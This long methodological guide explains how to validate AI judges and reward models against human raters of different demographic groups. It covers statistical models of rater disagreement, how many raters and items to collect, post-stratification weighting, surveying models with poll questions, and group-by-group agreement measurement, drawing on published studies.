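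The same numbers also produce the pattern that Orlikowski and colleagues found in both studies. The table shows how often you would correctly guess one person's label if you knew how the average person saw the item.

| What else you know about the rater | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% |
| Group | 75.6% |
| The rater's own strictness | 82.3% |
| The rater's own strictness and group | 82.3% |

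Knowing a rater's group improves prediction by 0.6 points for an unfamiliar rater and not at all for a familiar one. Groups can therefore be nearly useless for predicting one person's ratings and still determine which label a dataset records. Someone validating a judge rarely needs to predict individuals, but does need to know whether a different pool of raters would have produced different reference labels.

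A judge that always follows the stricter group's majority would match that majority on every item and the lenient group's majority on 84% of items. Scored against individual labels instead, it would agree with 75.6% of the stricter group's labels and 73.1% of the lenient group's, and developers could easily dismiss a gap of 2.5 points.

The share of majorities that reverse depends on the items. If the cutoff were 1.5 standard deviations above the average item, so that most items were plainly harmless, only about 5% would reverse. DICES and DIVE both used material meant to be difficult, so their results probably overstate how often groups would disagree about ordinary chatbot replies.

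However, the example understates the problem because it assumes that a group is equally strict about everything. Black and White raters in DICES hardly differed on average but were 34 points apart on the lynching conversation. The model needs another term for how a group reacts to a particular item. If 0.05 of the 0.28 labeled as noise were variation of this kind, the two groups would have opposite majorities on about 23% of items instead of 16%.

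### Checking your own data

You need individual labels, the raters' traits, items that people from every group have labeled, and many labels from each rater. If each rater labels only one item, you cannot tell whether a harsh label reflects a strict rater or noise. The section on recruiting covers how many raters you need.

1. Fit the multilevel model. With only two or three groups, a direct estimate of the group variance is unreliable, so estimate the gap between the groups first. For two groups that make up shares p and 1 − p of the raters, the group variance is p × (1 − p) × gap². In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.28² ≈ 0.02.
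2. Use a logistic version for yes-or-no labels, and do not compare its percentages with those from an ordinary regression. It fixes the noise variance at π²/3, or about 3.29. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) used both versions to estimate how much of the disagreement between doctors depended on the grading criterion. The ordinary regression gave 3.9% and the logistic one 6.9%.
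3. Shuffle the group memberships among the raters, refit the model and record the gap. Do this about 1,000 times. If the real gap is no wider than most of the shuffled ones, you have no good evidence of a group effect. Move each rater's labels together, because labels from one person are not independent.
4. Find each group's majority label on every item, using the same number of raters from each group, and count the items where the majorities differ. Then count again with the shuffled groups. If 60 of 300 items reverse with the real groups and an average of 45 reverse with the shuffled ones, the groups probably account for about 15 reversals, or 5% of the items.
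5. Read the items with the clearest reversals. If they share a topic, report the judge's agreement on that topic separately.

The same test works for groups that are not demographic. Raters' answers to a few questions about beliefs predicted toxicity labels better than race or gender did. You can sort raters by those answers and see whether this produces more reversals than sorting them by age or race. If it does, beliefs are the better unit for that task. Demographic groups are still more practical in one way, because the census measures the size of most of them. You cannot weight the labels of a group defined by its beliefs to match the public unless you know how large that group is.

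## Recruiting a rater pool: groups, numbers and weights

Anyone who cannot find suitable labels for validating an AI judge has to collect new ones. The steps are to define the population the judge should represent, choose the groups to compare, set the number of items and raters, collect the labels and then weight them. Early choices limit later ones, since labels cannot be weighted by a trait that raters were never asked about.

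### Name the population

"Humans" could mean the people who use a product, the people its decisions affect, or all the adults in a country. The judge from the first section agrees with group A 82% of the time and with group B 62%, so its overall agreement rate is 78% for a product whose users are 80% group A, and 72% for a public split evenly between the groups. Writing down the population before collecting any labels reduces the temptation to pick the figure that makes the judge look better.

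### Choose the groups

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to correct labels from an unrepresentative pool. They advise researchers to start with social science research on which traits affect people's labels and their willingness to do this kind of work. They then recommend asking raters about the ones that a census or high-quality survey also records, because weighting requires figures for both the pool and the population.

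For toxicity labels, good candidates for grouping raters are how important religion is to them and whether they belong to the groups under discussion. For chatbot answers, age is a good candidate. Developers can also group raters by belief if they copy a question word for word from a national survey, which will have published how the public answered.

Combining traits quickly raises the number of raters needed, and so the cost. The image-safety dataset DIVE crossed gender, age and ethnicity to make 30 groups, and a reliable comparison may need more than 100 raters in each. Comparing a few broad groups well is better unless there is good evidence that a combination matters.

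### Set the number of raters per item

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could have one person label each of 1,000 items, or 20 people label each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, built a simulator to find out which split best separates a good AI model from a slightly worse one. They work at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, and their paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. The simulation has four steps:

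1. Fit a statistical distribution to the human labels in a real dataset, then draw a number of items and several human labels for each.
2. Give model A labels from the same distribution as the humans. Do the same for model B, but distort its labels by an amount called ε.
3. Score both models against the human labels.
4. Mix the two models' labels at random and score them again, many times over, to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

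Since model B is worse by design, a good split should give a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The budgets tested ranged from 100 to 50,000 labels, with up to 500 raters per item.

The study used five datasets. The first two are Kumar and colleagues' toxicity labels and the DICES safety ratings. The third, D3code, has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries labeled for offensiveness. The last two come from 2,000 tweets about jobs, one with labels for the tweet's point of view and the other with labels for job changes.

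The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result when ε was 0.3. "Majority label" means scoring a model by how often it matches the most common human label. "Spread of labels" means scoring it by total variation, which measures how far the model's mix of labels is from the raters' mix.

| Dataset | Majority label: total labels | Raters per item | Spread of labels: total labels | Raters per item |
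|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. It reports that about 1,000 labels can be enough if they are divided between items and raters to suit the measure. It recommends more items for testing whether a model matches the majority, and more raters per item for testing whether it captures the range of opinion.

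Three to five raters per item is an awkward compromise. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. The majority vote will be wrong 35% of the time with three raters, 32% with five and 25% with eleven. A single rater is wrong 40% of the time, but the same budget then covers several times as many items, and the errors average out. Five raters also give little information about the range of opinion, because a 3–2 vote could easily come from a population split 80–20. When ε was only 0.1, results for the spread of labels got worse as the number of raters per item rose to about ten, and improved only after that.

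But the larger numbers of raters in the table are poor choices for validating a judge. With 500 labels and 80 raters per item, the test set has six conversations, and with 250 labels and 240 raters per item, it has one tweet. That can work in a simulator, where items are interchangeable, but a developer would learn almost nothing about how the judge handles other topics. The case for more than ten raters also depends on p-values. When Pandita and colleagues looked instead for the narrowest confidence interval, the best number of raters for measuring the spread of labels was between one and eight on all five datasets. They have not tested their advice on newly collected labels because they could not afford to collect them.

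Other evidence is similarly mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), on machine translation, found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), by the same group as the simulator study, found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer.

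The simulator also treated labels on different items as independent, although one person usually labels many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption by resampling real labels together with the people who gave them. On the toxicity data, where each rater labeled a batch of 20 comments, the total number of labels needed for the majority label rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, with ε at 0.2, even 50,000 labels were not enough. A thousand labels is therefore better treated as a rough minimum.

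When a judge will be compared with several groups, about 11 raters per group for each item is a reasonable choice. This gives every group its own majority label, avoids ties when there are two options, and leaves money for a few hundred items.

### Set the number of raters per group

How many raters each group needs depends on the smallest agreement gap worth finding. Suppose a judge agrees with one group 75% of the time and with another 70%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That chance is the study's power. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the standard formula for the number of labels per group:

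n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates, 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 sets the power. The result is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 labels per group. With 300 labels per group, the sample size in an example from UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* with the same five-point gap, the power is only about 28%, so a study of that size would usually miss the gap.

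The formula assumes that every label is independent, but labels from one person tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that lies between raters. Here the outcome is whether a label matches the judge's, so the ICC is high if the judge agrees with some people much more than with others. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which deals with the same problem for students taught in groups, multiplies the sample size by a design effect:

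design effect = 1 + ICC × (m − 1)

With m = 20 labels per rater and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95, so each group needs about 2,430 labels, or 122 raters. At 11 raters per item from each group, these labels cover 221 items.

| Labels per rater | Design effect | Labels per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,500 | 300 |
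| 20 | 1.95 | 2,430 | 122 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 4,300 | 87 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 7,420 | 75 |

Asking each rater for more labels soon stops helping, because a group needs at least 63 raters to detect this gap however many items each one labels. DICES planned for ten raters in each of 12 groups. At this ICC, ten raters giving 350 labels each would provide only as much information as about 190 independent labels. A larger gap needs far fewer raters. For example, 29 raters per group with 20 labels each would be enough to tell 80% from 70%.

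The ICC of 0.05 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, but they can be higher. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, differences in raters' strictness accounted for 27–33% of the variance in ratings. At an ICC of 0.30, the example would need about 418 raters per group. Agreement with a judge probably varies less between people than strictness does, because a strict rater will match the judge on items the judge flags and differ on items the judge passes.

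A pilot can check the ICC, but a small one gives an imprecise estimate. If 30 raters label 20 items each and the estimated ICC is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.025, so the true value could easily be 0.10. That would raise the requirement to 181 raters per group, which is the more sensible number to plan for.

### Collect the labels

It's better to recruit the same number of people from each group, even if the groups' sizes in the population are very different, because the smaller sample limits how precisely you can measure the gap between them. Weights can restore the population's proportions later.

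Every group should label each item. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) warns that with few raters per item, people with the relevant background may never see it. If a group makes up a tenth of the pool and five raters are assigned at random, about 59% of items will get no label from that group. Having every group label the same items also makes comparisons fairer, because no group gets an easier or harder set.

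Developers should store every label with an anonymous rater code and cap the number of labels per person so that a few busy raters do not dominate. Recruiting by group requires some personal information at the start, which a recruitment platform may already hold. A developer can ask the same questions again after the labeling, as Aroyo and colleagues did for DICES, so that the questions do not influence the labels. People whose answers differ may have misreported a trait.

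### Weight the labels

Post-stratification gives each rater a weight so that every group counts in proportion to its share of the population:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose a pool has 900 raters from group A and 100 from group B, but the population is split evenly between the two groups. Each member of group A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and each member of group B gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. For the same judge as before, weighting lowers the reported agreement from 0.80 to 0.72. HUMAINE used weights like these to match its voters to the population.

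The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on 100 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. A balanced pool of 360 people would have given estimates as precise as those from these 1,000. If each person gives one label, the margin of error on the agreement rate rises from about 2.5 points either way to about 5. Kish's formula doesn't count the precision lost when the same person gives several labels, so the design effect still applies.

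Recruiting equal groups from a lopsided population makes the overall figure somewhat less precise but measures the smaller group much better. If 90% of the population belongs to group A and the pool has 500 people from each group, the effective sample size for the overall figure is about 610, instead of the 1,000 that proportional recruitment would give.

Eckman and colleagues tested weighting in a simulation with 3,000 tweets. Half of the simulated population was quicker to call a tweet offensive, but that half supplied only a third of the labels. They duplicated its labels until the two halves were equal, then trained a small language model on them. Its predicted probabilities were about as close to the original raters' views as those of a model trained on a balanced pool, while models trained on unbalanced pools did worse. Standard accuracy scores (F1) barely differed between the models,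 so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction helped only on tweets that divided the raters.

This was close to an ideal case for weighting, because the two types of people differed only in ways the researchers had built in and knew how to correct.

### What weights cannot repair

If nobody from a group took part, its share of the pool is zero and no weight can be calculated for it. A developer can recruit some members or state that the result leaves the group out. Merging the group with a similar one assumes, without testing, that the two would agree.

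Weighting also relies on a group's raters resembling the rest of the group. People over 65 who sign up for paid online studies may be more comfortable with technology than most people their age, and giving each of them a weight of 5 does not correct for that. Recruiting more raters from the same website will not help either, but comparing them with a few dozen recruited by post or telephone could show whether the two sets differ.

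If nobody records raters' attitudes, such as the beliefs about racism that Sap and colleagues measured, an imbalance in them is harder to notice. Suppose half the population holds some belief but only 20% of the pool does, and a judge agrees with 60% of the believers' labels and 80% of the others'. The reported agreement is 76%, but agreement across the population would be 70%. Weighting by age and race will barely change the 76% if the belief is equally common at every age and in every racial group. As Eckman and colleagues point out, weighting reduces bias only when the traits it uses are related to the labels.

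### Objections to collecting identity data

The first objection is cost. Rastogi and colleagues paid each person $22.50 to score about 50 images, or roughly 45 cents an image. At that rate, 2,430 labels per group would cost about $1,100, before the recruiting platform's fees. Covering 30 groups would take 3,660 people and about $33,000, which many teams could not justify.

Most teams do not need 30 groups, and one pool can serve several comparisons. With 244 raters, half under 45 and half Democrats, a developer has 122 people on each side of both comparisons. If half of each age group are Democrats, neither comparison distorts the other. A team with less money can look only for gaps of ten points or more, or concentrate its labels on topics where it expects groups to disagree.

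Privacy is the more serious objection. A label on a post about abortion or religion can be sensitive when it is linked to the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and a rare combination of traits may identify the person. Eckman and colleagues note that even publishing the weights may raise confidentiality concerns. In the example above, anyone who sees a weight of 5 can tell that the rater belongs to group B. They recommend using established methods for sharing sensitive survey data and add that collecting traits may require approval from an ethics board.

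A developer can reduce the risk by asking only about traits it will use, keeping the answers and labels in separate files, and publishing results only for groups above a minimum size. Raters should also be free to decline. Most of Pei and Jurgens' raters answered, but 44 of the 252 people in Homan and colleagues' analysis did not report their race or ethnicity. Leaving out people who decline could skew the pool again, so the judge's agreement with them is worth reporting separately.

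## Finding out whose opinions the judge holds by default

Before paying hundreds of raters, a developer can run a cheaper test by giving the judge multiple-choice questions from an opinion poll and comparing its answers with those pollsters have already collected from different groups of people. The comparison gives a first idea of which raters the judge may agree with, although answering a survey is a different task from judging text.

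### Putting poll questions to a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed this test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, on topics such as guns, health, privacy and personal relationships. Thousands of Americans typically answered each poll and reported their backgrounds, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over, answered every question.

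The researchers give the model a question with lettered options and read off the probability it assigns to each letter. They leave out any "refused" option and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They call the result the model's opinions, but do not claim that a model has views of its own. The same goes for a model's "beliefs" below.

The representativeness score compares these probabilities with the shares of a group who chose each option:

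representativeness = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability you would have to move, and across how many options, to turn one distribution of answers into the other. W is at most N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all." The model's probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the group's shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. After the first, second and third options, the model's running totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and the group's are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to W = 0.9. The score for this question is 1 − 0.9 / 3 = 0.70.

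The distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal," a model that always picks the next option scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0. A measure that ignored the order would give both models the same score.

### What counts as a high score

A model with no opinions can score higher than 0.70, so that score is a weaker match than it sounds. The table compares three sets of answers with the divided group above and with a more united group, whose shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.

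| Model's answers | Score with the divided group | Score with the united group |
|---|---|---|
| The model above (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Always the first option, which is both groups' favorite | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| The same probability for every option | 0.83 | 0.60 |

A model that spreads its answers evenly matches the divided group better than a model that always gives that group's favorite answer. It matches the divided group much better than the united one, although it leans toward neither. A low score with a group can therefore mean that the group's members agree strongly with one another and the model's answers are spread out. Developers can check for this by testing whether the judge matches each group better than evenly spread answers do.

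The opposite problem is that averaging over all questions makes differences between groups look smaller than they are. A model must score the same with two groups on the questions they answer the same way. If the groups agree on 80% of the questions, an average difference of 0.05 means a difference of 0.25 on the other 20%.

### What the 2023 study found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. None represented the US public's opinions well. All 60 demographic groups in the study were closer to the overall public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

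Which groups' opinions a model matched most closely depended on how developers had trained it. Base models, which have learned only to continue text from the internet, came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

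| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The newer model, text-davinci-003, scored worse with every group, but its score fell least with liberals and high earners. Much of the drop came from its certainty. On most questions, it gave more than 99% of the probability to one option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of Democrats. When the researchers sharpened each group's answers until the most common one dominated, the model was close to the majority views of liberals and moderates. This fits the formula in the first section, in which training on human feedback turns a modest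 majority among raters into near-unanimity.

The older model ada, by contrast, had the highest score of the nine models with every political and income group. This may only be because its answers were more evenly spread.

The shift is consistent with the backgrounds of the InstructGPT raters described earlier, who were well educated and none of whom reported being 65 or older. All nine models matched that age group's opinions poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring the raters' make-up from the scores, because the data and raters behind OpenAI's products are not public. The feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models, so training on feedback does not always move a model's opinions toward those of liberal graduates.

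A model can also be close to different groups on different topics. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion. A developer whose judge will score answers about religion should check the judge's own answers to questions about religion, because it may match a different group there than it does overall.

### Surveying a reward model

Reward models score texts and cannot pick an option from a list, so Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, showed the reward model each question with one possible answer at a time. The softmax formula turns the rewards into probabilities by raising e to the power of each reward and dividing by the sum of these powers. If the four answers earn rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which the researcher can compare with a group's answers as before.

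Elle tested seven open-source reward models in 2024 on 493 OpinionQA questions and on PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations with people whose backgrounds are on record. The overall match with PRISM's participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 and depended far more on the reward model than on the participants' group. This range is hard to interpret because softmax is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Doubling all four rewards in the example would raise the first answer's probability from 0.64 to 0.87 without changing the ranking, and some models' scales differ by far more than a factor of two.

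The order of the groups is more informative, and it was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The models were worst at matching some religious groups and people with more extreme political views, and best at matching people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is closer to the pattern for base models in 2023 than to the one for OpenAI's feedback-trained models. People with extreme political views probably answer many questions similarly, so vague answers would match them badly whichever way the judge leaned, and the ranking alone cannot rule out that explanation for their poor match.

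In both studies, the researchers also tried sociodemographic prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group. They did this by adding a short self-description, instructing the model to answer as such a person, or adding an earlier survey question that the person had supposedly answered. Most of the 2023 models moved somewhat closer to the opinions of the 22 groups tested, but by similar amounts for all of them, so the gaps between groups remained.

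With reward models, the same three methods had effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, on a scale where 0.1 usually counts as small. Most reward models matched a group better without the instruction than with it. Naming a group in the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to correct a reward model's default opinions.

A group of judges can match the public closely even if no single judge does. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulated a population of users by mixing ten reward models in different proportions. This population scored 0.839 for its match with the US public, higher than any model in the 2023 study. The mixtures disagreed with one another, as people do, and a single confident model cannot reproduce this disagreement. The population still matched people aged 18 to 29 (0.840) better than those aged 65 and over (0.818).

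### Benchmark scores do not reveal social bias

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models to find out whether higher-scoring models were also less biased. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and 11 were language models whose training on preferences lets researchers calculate an implied reward.

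One of their tests used 2,123 pairs of sentences that continue the same short text, one with a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Another used sentences that differ only in whether a worker is "he," "she" or "they." Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, the score had almost no correlation with the size of the gender bias in the second test (−0.09), but it correlated with avoiding racial (0.56) and religious (0.52) stereotypes in the first.

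Better reward models were less biased on race and religion but not on gender. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favored the gender stereotype, and none favored its opposite. The improvement on race and religion may be weak evidence about the benchmark, because it disappeared when the researchers compared models built on the same family of base models.

An overall bias score can hide opposite biases on different topics. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, chose the sentence without the stereotype in 49% of all pairs, which looks almost neutral. But it chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and avoided it in 60% of the pairs about religion.

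These tests measure stereotypes, so they cannot show which group of raters' opinions a reward model matches. They do show that a model with a high benchmark score still needs to be checked.

### How beliefs affect verdicts

A judge whose survey answers lean one way might still score texts fairly, as a good debate judge does. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*. They wrote 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, some harmful, some false and some matters of opinion. Fifteen models rated how persuasive each argument was from 1 to 7 under four prompts, one of which told them to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed.

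The simplest arguments were single-sentence assertions that gave no reason or evidence. Human raters gave both "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a score of 1. One AI judge gave the first a 1 and the second a 6, and praised the second for relying on evidence, though it contained none.

The average score gap between denying and asserting a harmful claim ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 points for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gap, for false claims, was about 3.4 points. None of the four prompts removed the gaps for harmful and false claims, and the instruction to ignore agreement widened them in 35–43% of conditions. When judges scored an unsupported assertion 5 or higher, their written reasoning mentioned the lack of evidence in 88% of cases.

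The effect also appeared when models graded essays and judged debates, though its size depended heavily on the judge. Gemma-2-9b scored equally well-written essays 3.40 points lower when their conclusion went against its beliefs, while Llama-3.1-8B's penalty was only 0.24 points. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' scores became unreliable when the correct answer they were given conflicted with what they had learned in training.

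To see where the effect comes from, Zahraei and colleagues tested the Tulu-3 model after each of three training stages. The table shows the average gap, in points, with the first prompt.

| Training stage | How the model learns | Harmful claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | By imitating example answers | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | From pairs of answers, one marked as better | 2.44 | 3.29 |
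| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | From tasks whose answers a program can check | 2.38 | 3.14 |

The gap was there after the first stage, grew most in the second and barely changed in the third. The second stage uses preference data, which is where the choices of human or AI raters enter the training. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap to the data rather than the training method, but both changed between Tulu-3's stages, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

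A judge should arguably score "cannot cure" higher because it is true, so the researchers tested whether training could also change scores when there are no facts to get right. They invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most extreme examples, and the average changes were between 1 and 1.7 points.

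Almost everyone agrees about bleach, so a judge's belief about it would not bring the judge closer to one group of raters than another. Its beliefs on contested topics could, because people's opinions also influence how they rate arguments. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 840 British adults rated the same arguments about immigration as stronger when they agreed with them.

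Suppose that in 20% of a test set's items, the two answers are equally good but take opposite sides of a political issue, and the judge and the raters always choose the side they agree with. On the other items, the judge agrees with each rater 80% of the time. Overall, it will agree with raters who share its view 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 84% of the time, and with raters who hold the opposite view 64% of the time. Real raters and judges are less predictable, so the gap would usually be smaller.

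The evidence from AI judges is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an AI judge rated arguments as clearer and better supported when they went against the beliefs of the model that wrote them. That study looked at the debaters' beliefs rather than the judge's, so it does not directly contradict Zahraei and colleagues, but it would be a counterexample if the judge and the debaters had similar beliefs. Most of the 15 models in the persuasion study were small, and the largest judges of 2026 may behave differently.

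### How far to trust a survey

Critics of these surveys argue that forced-choice answers are unstable and can change when a question is reworded. Elle cites 2024 work by Röttger and colleagues, who reported that language models often refuse such questions or answer them inconsistently. Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held up when they changed the prompt and the order of the options. Elle found no significant effect on the ranking of answers, but checked only one survey question.

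Tests of stereotypes give clearer evidence of instability. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete the sentence, the five reward models they studied most closely changed between 9% and 32% of their choices between male, female and neutral wording. The share of pairs in which Skywork-8B favored "he" over "she" fell from 73% to 61%. InternLM2-7B went from avoiding stereotypes overall to favoring them. A difference between two groups is weak evidence if a new prompt can produce a change of the same size.

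A second objection is that survey answers may not predict a judge's verdicts. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether their results would carry over to open-ended uses. An example from Zahraei and colleagues suggests that direct questions can miss differences that appear in ratings. GPT-4o-mini refused to say whether atheists or Jews are more moral, yet it rated "Atheists are moral" 5 out of 7 for persuasiveness and "Jews are moral" only 2. None of these studies surveyed a set of judges and then checked whether the answers predicted which raters each judge agreed with, so it remains unknown whether a survey can replace a comparison with real raters.

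The survey is still useful for deciding which groups and topics to spend money on. A developer could run it as follows:

1. Choose questions on the topics the judge will handle, and concentrate on those that divide the groups. OpinionQA covers only the United States, so a product for another country needs a different survey.
2. Ask each question in several wordings, with the options in different orders. If the judge does not reveal its probabilities, ask 100 times and count the answers. The margin of error on each share will then be at most about 10 points either way.
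3. Compare the judge's score with that of evenly spread answers, and check that any difference between groups appears in every wording.
4. Write pairs of equally good answers on opposite sides of the same issues, and have the judge choose between them in both orders. If it usually chooses the side that its survey answers favor, recruit raters who hold each view and compare its agreement with both.

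## Measuring the judge's agreement group by group

An opinion survey gives only indirect evidence of which raters a judge may match. To measure the match directly, a developer has the judge label the same items as raters whose traits are on record, then calculates how often it agrees with each group. The calculation is simple, but the result is hard to interpret, and researchers who made this comparison on similar data have named different groups as the best matched.

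### The procedure

1. Store one row for every label, with the item, the rater's anonymous code and traits, the rater's label, the judge's label and whether the two match. Do not merge the raters' labels into a majority label first.
2. Calculate the judge's agreement rate with each rater, then average these rates within each group. A rater with 200 labels then counts no more than one with 20.
3. Fit the logistic version of the earlier multilevel model, this time to predict whether the two labels match: log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + group + item + rater. Here p is the probability of a match, and the group term measures the agreement gap.
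4. Put an interval around the gap. Draw raters at random with replacement, keep each person's labels together, recalculate the gap, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. With 122 raters per group, 20 labels each and the intraclass correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, an observed gap of five points would have an interval of roughly 1.5 to 8.5 points. Treating every label as independent would give 2.5 to 7.5, which is too narrow.
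5. As with the opinion survey, repeat the calculation with several wordings of the prompt and check that the gap keeps its direction.

### Conflicting answers about the best-matched group

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared datasets and models with labels from a varied pool of raters on social acceptability and hate speech detection. The datasets and models agreed most with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and least with nonbinary people and non-native English speakers.

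Later researchers got different answers, even from the same data. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that used *POPQUORN*. Sun and colleagues found that models agreed best with White women. Schäfer and colleagues found that models agreed better with White raters but no better with women. On hate speech, Santy and colleagues found that models agreed best with Asian Americans.

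These studies used different models, prompts and measures of agreement, any of which could explain their conflicting results. Two teams have since applied one method to several datasets.

### Three models, three prompts, four datasets

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave each model three differently worded prompts, so every text received nine model labels, about 75,000 in all. They checked whether each model label matched each human rater's label. They then used logistic regression to predict the matches from the rater's gender, race and education, the prompt, and how divided the raters were.

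The table shows which raters the models matched more often. Some of the differences for politeness were not statistically significant.

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality, toxicity | Women and nonbinary people | Non-White | No college degree |
| *POPQUORN*, offensiveness | Women and nonbinary people, for GPT-4o mini only | White | No college degree |
| *POPQUORN*, politeness | Women and nonbinary people | White | College degree |
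| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | Men | Not recorded | No significant difference |

The three models mostly favored the same groups within a dataset, but the favored groups changed between datasets. Brown and colleagues concluded that the differences come from the data, the task or the rater pool, and that models have no general tendency to side with one group. The education results are the least trustworthy because a change of direction between datasets could be a coding mistake. The published counts place college graduates in the "majority" group for one dataset and in the "minority" group for the others.

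Brown and colleagues call the gaps small because the probability of agreeing with any group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. These figures appear to be regression coefficients, converted so that 0.50 means no difference. If so, 0.55 is an odds ratio of about 1.22, and a model that matched one group 70% of the time would match the other group 74% of the time. A developer would need about 190 raters per group, with 20 labels each, to detect a gap of that size reliably.

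By far the strongest predictor of a match was label entropy, a measure of how divided the raters were on an item:

label entropy = −[sum of p(x) × log p(x)] / log(n)

Here p(x) is the share of raters who chose label x, and n is the number of labels. With two labels, the entropy is 0 if five raters all agree, 0.72 if they split 4–1 and 0.97 if they split 3–2. The models matched raters much less often on items with high entropy.

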